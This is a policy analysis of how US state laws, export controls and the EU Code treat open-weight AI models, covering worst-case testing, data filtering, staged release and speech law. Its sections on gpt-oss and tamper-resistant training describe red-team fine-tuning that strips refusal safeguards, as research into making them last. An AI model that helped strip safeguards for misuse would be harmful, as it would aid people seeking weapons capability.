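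Few Chinese open-weight developers are likely to meet both the compute and revenue tests. The revenue test has no geographical limit, so Alibaba easily passes it. But it would also need to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and even Kimi K3 probably used much less. Z.ai's revenue is still too low, so it would face no fines under either act even if it trained a model above that threshold next year.

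If a foreign company met both tests, California's attorney general would still have to bring it before a court. American courts generally require a real connection between the defendant and the state, such as an office or paying customers. Posting a file that some Californians download may not be enough. If a Chinese company ignored the case and lost, a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American state's fine.

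The states can realistically enforce these laws against foreign companies with substantial American business. New York's registration rule might help a little, because a large foreign developer would have to name its main owners and three contacts. But the daily fine for not registering adds up to only $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

### Where can export controls work?

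*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), a September article in Lawfare, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is access to a closed model on a company's server, which is where the June controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models applied. They required a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic took the models offline for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time.

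The controls lasted nearly three weeks. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the administration lifted them after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and argues that they were hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Their legal basis was also uncertain. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, and a Lawfare article raises similar doubts.

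The government has clearer authority over private transfers of unpublished weights, which the withdrawn January 2025 rule would have controlled, than over publication. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that the exemption for published information covers any weights posted without restrictions on sharing them. To prevent publication, the government would have to change that exemption and would probably face a free-speech challenge.

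US export controls have even less effect on Chinese weights, which don't originate in the United States. The US government can restrict sales to a Chinese developer, for instance by placing it on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it many American goods and technologies. This could slow the developer's next model, but it wouldn't stop an American from downloading the current one. The Lawfare analysis of Chinese models' popularity casts doubt even on the slowdown, since the gap with American models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls.

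In August 2025 Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had suggested the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. A year later, some officials were suggesting such controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, they were responding to alleged distillation of American models. Stout reports that after officials accused Moonshot, the options included sanctions and the Entity List. A restriction based on distillation wouldn't depend on weapons capability, so it could apply to a harmless model but not to one that was good at virology.

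An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks or domestic misuse. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes requiring safety testing for Chinese models, as for any others. American officials can test published weights without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and could then warn hospitals or DNA suppliers about their findings. Testing before publication would require cooperation from the developer or its government.

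China's government has much more power over Chinese developers before they release a model than any Western regulator does. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

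## Can a duty to prevent weapons misuse be met once the weights are public?

A developer can meet a duty to prevent weapons misuse if it shows before release that its model would give little help with a weapon even after a skilled attacker had modified it. Safeguards trained into the model are a weaker basis for release, because outside testers have usually removed them with modest effort. If a model has a dangerous ability, its developer may have to keep the weights private to satisfy a strict duty. Most of the duties that California and New York have enacted are not that strict.

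### What do the duties demand?

| Duty | Is evidence of low capability enough? | Are lasting safeguards enough? | Could the developer have to withhold the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only (SB 53 and the RAISE Act, all frontier developers) | Not needed | Not needed | No |
| Following one's own framework (the same acts, large frontier developers) | Usually | If the framework accepts them | Only if the framework rules out release |
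| Reasonable care (SB 1047, vetoed) | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if it has neither |
| Appropriate mitigation to an acceptable level (EU Act and Code) | Yes, with a safety margin | Yes, if they withstand fine-tuning | Yes, if it has neither |
| No release at unreasonable risk (SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act) | Yes | Yes, if the remaining risk is reasonable | Yes, if it has neither |

An open developer can meet a disclosure duty by reporting accurately, however dangerous its model is. But a duty to follow its own safety framework can amount to a ban on release, even if the company didn't intend one. For example, a company that has promised to screen every request to its most capable models can't screen requests to downloaded copies, so the duty bars it from publishing those models' weights.

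Reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, but the EU Code and the release bans also limit the risk that may remain. Under those rules, a company could take every sensible precaution and still not be allowed to publish its model.

None of these laws requires a guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model. An open developer could not give one, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Safeguards can at most make harmful modification slow, expensive or difficult.

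### Can a developer show that its model lacks dangerous abilities?

OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical experts, good infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They then played the attacker, making one version of the model that no longer refused dangerous requests and another that they had also trained, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology.

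Testing only the released version would have been badly misleading, because that version refused to answer long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat and so scored zero. The fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent on the same questions. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after extra training to improve this.

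The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four in-house tests and worse on the others. On four outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, versions of the ones Reflection later used for Beam, it averaged about the same as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

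According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

This is good evidence that the model was below OpenAI's threshold at the time, but it has several limits:

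- Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and none measured whether a person could make anything.
- The training data were fairly small, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training.
- They did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do.
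- Some results had margins of error of several points.

The test also measured only what a capable attacker could do in mid-2025. The weights are still public, and attackers now have better tools and data. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

Cost is a poor reason for the companies these laws cover not to run such a test, since a million dollars is 1 percent of the minimum training cost in SB 1047. Yet few developers have reported running one. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found tests of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. They caution that other developers may have run tests without reporting them.

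There is also no agreed way to test a model for modification. Results vary with the data, the training settings and the kind of modification, and a safeguard that resists one attack can fail against another. A developer that tries one weak attack and fails has learned very little, but a law that merely requires "testing for modification" would treat that developer and OpenAI alike.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a stricter test for open releases. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, calls for worst-case tests with full access to the weights. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor its use. They leave how much lower to the developer's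 overall judgement.

### Do any safeguards survive modification?

The most promising safeguard is to remove hazardous text from the training data, so that the model never learns the material. Refusal training teaches the model not to output this knowledge but leaves it in the weights.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested data filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. In one version, a small language model then judged some of the flagged documents. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, a little over 8 percent of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

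The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the other safeguards in the study.

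Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and anyone able to run that attack could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data might be the real obstacle. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 building the fairly harmless datasets and tests that the study used, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

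Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, made them much worse at using the supplied text. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

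This weakness may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a novice might not understand the paper or know which one to look for. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but they knew of no test of whether large models with expert knowledge also search better than those without it. If so, filtering would still protect against novices who rely on the model to find the material.

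It's also uncertain whether the result holds for the models these laws cover. Each model in the study was trained on 550 billion tokens, which works out to 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. The tests used multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology rather than weapons tasks.

OpenAI had less encouraging results. It filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. One explanation is that half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering worked selectively in protein models, but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't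 rely on filtering alone and must test the finished model.

Tamper-resistant training instead starts with a model that already has the knowledge and tries to make the safeguards hard to remove, for instance by simulating attacks during training. Developers of these methods often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that the best safeguards of this kind last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

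*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls one such method, TAR, promising, but acknowledges that the field is at an early stage. *Deep Ignorance* had left TAR out of its comparison, partly because earlier independent tests found that it struggled against fine-tuning and harmed unrelated abilities. The independent tests deserve more weight, since an attacker can use methods that the safeguard's inventor did not think of.

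Reviews from 2026 are similarly cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models more easily than from closed ones. Tse and colleagues add that the usual evaluations can overstate how durable these safeguards are. They also describe early work on confining selected abilities to separate parts of a model, which the developer could withhold at release. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

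Filtering is therefore a reasonable precaution under the legal duties and may delay an attacker, while refusal training mainly prevents casual misuse. Neither would justify publishing a model that would clearly be dangerous without these safeguards.

### Is a staged or restricted release still open?

A developer can also release a model gradually. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the model's potential for misuse. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of how to release models whose risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. They would allow immediate full release only if the risk stayed acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and would suspend the release of any model that crossed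 a red line.

The American company Thinking Machines has taken a similar approach with Inkling-Small. In July 2026 it published the full weights of the larger Inkling but only previewed Inkling-Small, with weights to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company argues in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that a safe release depends on the outside world as well as the model, and that releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare.

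A staged release becomes open only when anyone can download the weights, however many partners already have access. A model that only vetted users can ever download is not open-weight, and it would fail the EU's licence test because those users could not freely pass it on. Vetted access can be a sensible compromise for a model with dangerous abilities, since outside researchers could still study the weights. But a small company or foreign university that failed the vetting would get none of the benefits of an open model.

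Staged release works best for finding problems that show up in ordinary use. It reveals much less about deliberate misuse, because a would-be attacker who knows the weights are coming can wait for them. Publishing the weights at the end of a staged release is also as irreversible as publishing them immediately, so the developer still needs to run a worst-case test first.

The AI Office's Code accepts staged access as a safety measure. But if a signatory had relied on filters to justify an API release, it would probably have to update its risk report before publishing the weights, because the filters would no longer apply.

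SB 53 handles staged releases less well. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" one. If a company sells API access in March and posts the same weights in September, the model is neither new nor obviously modified. The company could argue that its March report is enough, even if that report relied on filters that the September release lacks. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by treating a weight release as a possible modification.

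### A model just below its developer's threshold

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue spends $200 million on computing to train a model using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and wants to publish the weights. Its framework sets a biological danger threshold of 70 points on a set of tests, and the scores have a margin of error of 4 points either way. Real thresholds usually combine many tests with expert judgement, but a single score keeps the example simple.

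| Version tested | Score |
|---|---|
| The company's model as it would be released, with refusals | 15 |
| The same model without refusals | 61 |
| The same model after adversarial fine-tuning, with search tools | 67 |
| Best open-weight model already available, without refusals | 63 |

Under SB 53, the company can probably publish the weights, because its model is below the threshold it chose and the act does not require a safety margin. If its published summary gave only the score of 15 and implied that this was the highest score anyone could get from the model, the state might have a case against the company for making a misleading statement.

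The answer changes if the company has followed the advice of Tse and colleagues and written a lower threshold of 60 for open releases into its framework. Publishing the model would then violate the framework, and therefore the act. A drawback of letting companies write their own rules is that a company that adopts stricter voluntary standards takes on a legal risk that a less careful competitor avoids.

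The EU Code is much harder to satisfy because it requires a safety margin. With a 4-point margin of error, the fine-tuned model's true score could already be 71. The company must also act before release if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will *soon* become unacceptable. It could promise to tighten access to a closed model when better tools appear, but it can't do that for an open one, and 3 points is very little room for years of improvement by other people.

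The company's report to the AI Office must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have drawn out its full abilities, so the office would see the 67 as well as the 15. The release might be acceptable if the company had good evidence that it had set its threshold well below the point of real danger. Otherwise, the company should keep the model behind an API or train a new version on filtered data.

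### Two readings of reasonable care

SB 1047 would have covered this model, since it exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds. The bill did not define reasonable care, so whether the company could have published the model would have depended on how a court interpreted the phrase. No court will now interpret it under SB 1047, but ordinary negligence law uses the same phrase, so the question could come up in a lawsuit after a real attack.

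On one reading, a careful developer must foresee that people will remove its safeguards. The bill's text supports this reading, because its testing rules covered the removal of safeguards, and in AGORA's copy the tests were to take safeguards into account only "as appropriate". Unlike a cheaply fine-tuned copy, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed without fine-tuning also remained a derivative of the original, however much the removal cost.

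The score of 15 would then hardly matter. The company knows that strangers can turn its model into one that scores 67, perhaps more in a year or two, and that it could not respond if they did. If a model that scores around 70 is likely to help a novice make a biological weapon, a court might well find that the company was careless to publish.

Under the other reading, reasonable care depends on marginal risk and current practice. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the supporters' guide, defines reasonable care as what a reasonable person would have done in a similar situation. It also predicts that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Here, an attacker could already download a model that scores 63, and the company has run a more demanding test than most open developers have reported. On this view, the company has a good case for publishing.

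Current practice is the weaker part of that defence, because courts treat an industry's habits as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although most owners did not supply them. Similarly, if hardly any open developers test for tampering, it may only mean that most of them take too little care.

Asking what the attacker could have done anyway is also a problem when two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week. If an attacker uses one model, its developer could say that the attacker would otherwise have used the other. The other developer could have said the same if its model had been used. Read strictly, the test would excuse both developers, even though the attack might have been impossible if both had kept their weights private.

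A court could combine the two readings by requiring the developer to assume that its safeguards will fail, and then asking how much the model would add without them to what people can already do. This approach fits the bill's wording best, because its testing rules addressed modification and its definition of critical harm excluded some information that was already public.

On that approach, the company could probably have published the weights, since a 4-point lead over the existing model is within the margin of error. To make the comparison fair, it should first have fine-tuned the rival model too, which was possible because that model's weights are public. If the best model already available had scored 40, the same precautions would not have been enough, and the company would have had to remove the dangerous ability or withhold the weights.

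## Should an open-source exemption depend on weapons capability?

Legislators could exempt every open model, exempt none, end the exemption at a set amount of training compute, or end it when tests show that a model has CBRN capability. The last option fits the danger best, but only if a model has to pass a test to qualify. If untested models are exempt, developers have a reason not to test.

The table applies these four designs to two earlier example models, assuming both are open-weight. The first, from a large company, exceeds both the EU and state compute thresholds but learned no biology or chemistry. The second, from a small firm, is below both thresholds but can guide a graduate student through making a dangerous virus.

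| Design | Closest example | Large model without biology | Smaller virology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt every open model | White House framework, as first reported | Exempt | Exempt |
| Exempt none | SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | Must assess weapons risk | Not covered; too little compute |
| End the exemption at a compute line | EU AI Act | Must assess weapons risk | No weapons duties unless the Commission designates it |
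| End it when tests show CBRN capability | Early drafts of SB 1047 | Exempt from most duties once it passes | Must assess and reduce the risk, if someone tests it |

SB 53 has no open-source exemption and the EU Act does, but they treat these two models almost identically because both tie the duty to assess weapons risk mainly to compute.

### Exempting every open model

The case for a full exemption is that checks designed for closed models achieve little when applied to open ones. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, so treating them identically "would create paperwork without producing equal protection".

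It makes sense to exempt open developers from duties they can't perform, such as monitoring requests. Being unable to perform those duties doesn't justify exempting them from testing before release, which works for both open and closed models. Mark MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that publishing weights is a business choice and shouldn't exempt a company from testing.

Supporters of the exemption reply that testing rules would protect the largest companies from competition. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks call this regulatory capture. Microsoft's letter opposes a ban on open weights because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

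Equal access may not be enough for defenders. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi points out that attackers who get a model at the same time as defenders can do a lot of damage before defenders finish fixing their software. The problem could be worse in biology. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that capable models could help people weaponise pandemic viruses quickly, while defences would take years to deploy even in the best case.

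A more cautious version would keep the exemption until something goes wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests pressing for pre-emptive action only when waiting for the first warning would be too late, and concludes that criminal hacking with open weights doesn't meet that test. An engineered pandemic comes much closer, because the first successful attack could itself be catastrophic.

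### Exempting none

Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. In his view, whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

This approach also avoids having to define "open". Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into open and closed a dangerous oversimplification. The Abundance Institute (2024) told NTIA to expect "dozens if not hundreds" of variations in openness. An exemption has to draw a line somewhere among them, and companies can then design their releases to qualify.

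The main objection to mandatory testing is its cost. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) notes that a wealthy laboratory can absorb this cost more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei would therefore exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from start-ups and universities. The law firm considers this the right structure but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone.

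However, Anthropic's more detailed proposal from June identifies those models by training compute and the developer's finances. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*, it would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers rather than particular models, which would make a company's status even easier to predict. Neither proposal would cover the small firm with the virology model.

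### Ending the exemption at a compute line

With a compute threshold, a developer can tell whether its model will cross the line before it spends money on training. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that Europe mostly doesn't need new legislation, partly because the open-source exemption already ends once a model crosses the high-impact threshold.

The objection to a compute threshold is that some models well below it can answer many biology questions, as the pathogen test scores showed. Defenders of the threshold can reply that testing the largest models gives governments early warning, which is partly why NTIA recommended audits of some closed models in 2024.

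But the smaller model is still exempt when it comes out. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

### Ending the exemption when tests show capability

A capability test bases a developer's duties on how dangerous its model is. It exempts the developer of a harmless open model even if the model exceeds a compute threshold, and it covers the virology model despite its small size. *Beyond the Binary* favours tiered release, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes something similar, with government AI safety institutes leading the work on risk thresholds. Senator Cantwell's separate standards for open-source models could also take this form.

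Mishcon de Reya thinks capability thresholds are easier to justify in law than rules based on openness, because regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm.

Nobody knows whether a model qualifies for the exemption until someone tests it, so the exemption can't remove the duty to run that first test, and the test has to be cheap. Under the combined approach described earlier, developers of models trained with more than perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would run a short standard test, and those whose open models passed would be exempt from the other duties.

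### Dangerous compared with what?

A pass mark can be absolute, or it can depend on what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the best-known case for the second approach with a method for assessing marginal risk, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. For a model good at virology, an assessor would:

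1. describe who might misuse it and how
2. work out what those people could do without open models
3. list existing defences, such as DNA screening
4. measure what the model adds
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues found that research was not yet good enough to characterise the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. They argued that their method explained why the marginal risk was low in some cases. It also explained some disagreements, because earlier studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions.

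Regulators and companies have since adopted the idea, including NTIA in its 2024 report and OpenAI in its tests of gpt-oss. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI's comparison with existing models relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

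Small gains can add up under such a rule. Suppose it exempts any open model that scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. If the best open model scores 60, five releases that each add 3 points will bring the best score to 75. If real danger begins at 70, open models will have passed that level without any release breaking the rule. This could happen fairly quickly. Hedlin cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability.

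Supporters of the marginal approach can argue that blocking a fifth release achieves little if it is nearly a copy of a fourth that is already online, but this doesn't justify allowing the first four. A fixed ceiling on weapons capability would solve much of the problem. A comparison with existing models could then excuse a developer from extra duties only if the new model fell below the ceiling.

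A ceiling would become harder to defend once a foreign laboratory published a model above it. Regulators might then raise the ceiling, but they would have to do so openly and give reasons, whereas a purely relative standard rises automatically with each release.

Better evidence about actual misuse would help with either standard. Farahany recounts that the legal scholar Daniel Ho thinks both openness and closure lack evidence, and that he proposes "adverse event reporting" like that used for drugs. This would work best for common harms such as fraud. Weapons attacks are so rare that several years without a report would be only weak evidence that the risk is low.

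### Who runs the test, and what if the results differ?

A developer testing its own model has a reason to find it harmless. Government testers are more independent, but there may be too few of them. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June 2026 that a proposed requirement for mandatory assessments would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It added that a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors, because there were only about five frontier laboratories.

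A test for open models would involve many developers. Reflection's biology comparison alone included 13 open-weight models, and CAISI couldn't examine each one in depth. Developers could run a short test themselves under a standard procedure, and CAISI could then repeat it on a random sample before release and on every model that scored near the pass mark.

Some secrecy is necessary, because developers could train their models on published test questions. Publishing detailed results for models already online might also help an attacker choose which one to download. But a developer can't contest a result it doesn't understand or plan for a rule it can't see, which is already a problem with the unpublished White House framework. It would be better to publish the method and pass mark, keep the questions secret, and give each developer its own full results.

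If the threshold is 70 and two competent teams score the same model at 66 and 73, the regulator shouldn't simply average the scores, because the lower one may only mean that one team fine-tuned the model less skilfully. If the higher score can be replicated, it should normally count, because it shows what an attacker could get from the model.

NTIA cautioned in 2024 that restrictions tied to specific benchmarks might miss important risks. For instance, a model that scores low on a virology test might still be able to help with nerve agents.

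With a capability test, a developer also can't know before training whether its model will qualify for the exemption. It can reduce the risk of an expensive failure by testing smaller trial models first and unfinished versions of the full model during training. The uncertainty is much less of a problem if failing the test gives the developer extra duties rather than automatically banning the model's release.

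The most serious design mistake would be to exempt a model until someone proves it dangerous. A developer that never tests its model for weapons capability would then keep its exemption, while a more careful competitor could lose it. Requiring a model to pass such a test before it is exempted removes that advantage, provided the rules specify a rigorous test that includes a version fine-tuned to remove refusals.

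### Could antitrust relief pay for open releases?

The laws described so far regulate developers that have already chosen to publish their models. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published on October 23, 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed encouraging more developers to publish theirs. They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around.

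Their proposal offers the leading laboratories a "safe harbor", or protection from liability, under antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. The laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation of this kind.

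Under the Manhattan Institute's plan, a laboratory that claimed antitrust relief would commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Like a capability-based exemption, the plan makes release depend on a test, but it offers the laboratory antitrust relief rather than fewer safety duties.

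A release deadline could bias the evaluation. If a laboratory had to release a model by June and the model scored just above the danger threshold in May, the laboratory and an evaluator it paid would both have reason to find a way to pass it. A laboratory that didn't want to release its model would have reason to fail it, since that would let the laboratory keep the weights private. Gupta and his co-authors say that laboratories already hold back even older models, partly because they fear distillation.

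Government evaluators would reduce the first problem. The law could address the second by requiring developers to release a substitute whenever a model failed. *Position* (2025) proposes making frontier laboratories release small "analog" versions of their models after a set delay. These might serve as the substitute, though they too would need testing.

Some critics reject the antitrust protection itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". The plan would also not cover any developer that never claimed the protection, so it couldn't replace a general testing rule.

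### Are weights speech?

In the United States, a rule that stops a company from publishing a model's weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. The State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, according to an article in Lawfare.

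Unlike source code, model weights can't be read by people. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law against distributing dangerous weights regulates what they do rather than what they express, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it calls the point contestable. If they are pure speech, the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

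Preventing a biological attack is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the law is narrowly tailored. A release ban that applied only to models with a demonstrated weapons capability would be easier to defend than one based on compute, which would also block harmless models. A ban on all open-weight releases would be the hardest to defend, because it would target publication itself. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulate open-weight models.

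Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should still include First Amendment protections. American courts developed these protections in cases about permits for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case, and allowed only a brief restraint while a judge decided.

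A law along those lines for model weights would name the dangerous capabilities and set a clear standard. The agency might have 30 days to approve a release or ask a court to block it, and the developer would keep the weights private until the court ruled. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders differ because a company could generally go to court only after a final order. The emergency orders would be vulnerable if judges decided that weights are speech.

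The burden of proof would matter most in close cases. If one team scored a model at 66 and another at 73, the government would have to convince a judge that the higher score was sound. A developer applying for an exemption could reasonably bear that burden if the only consequence of failing were more testing and paperwork. Requiring the developer to prove its model safe before it could publish at all would be much harder to justify.
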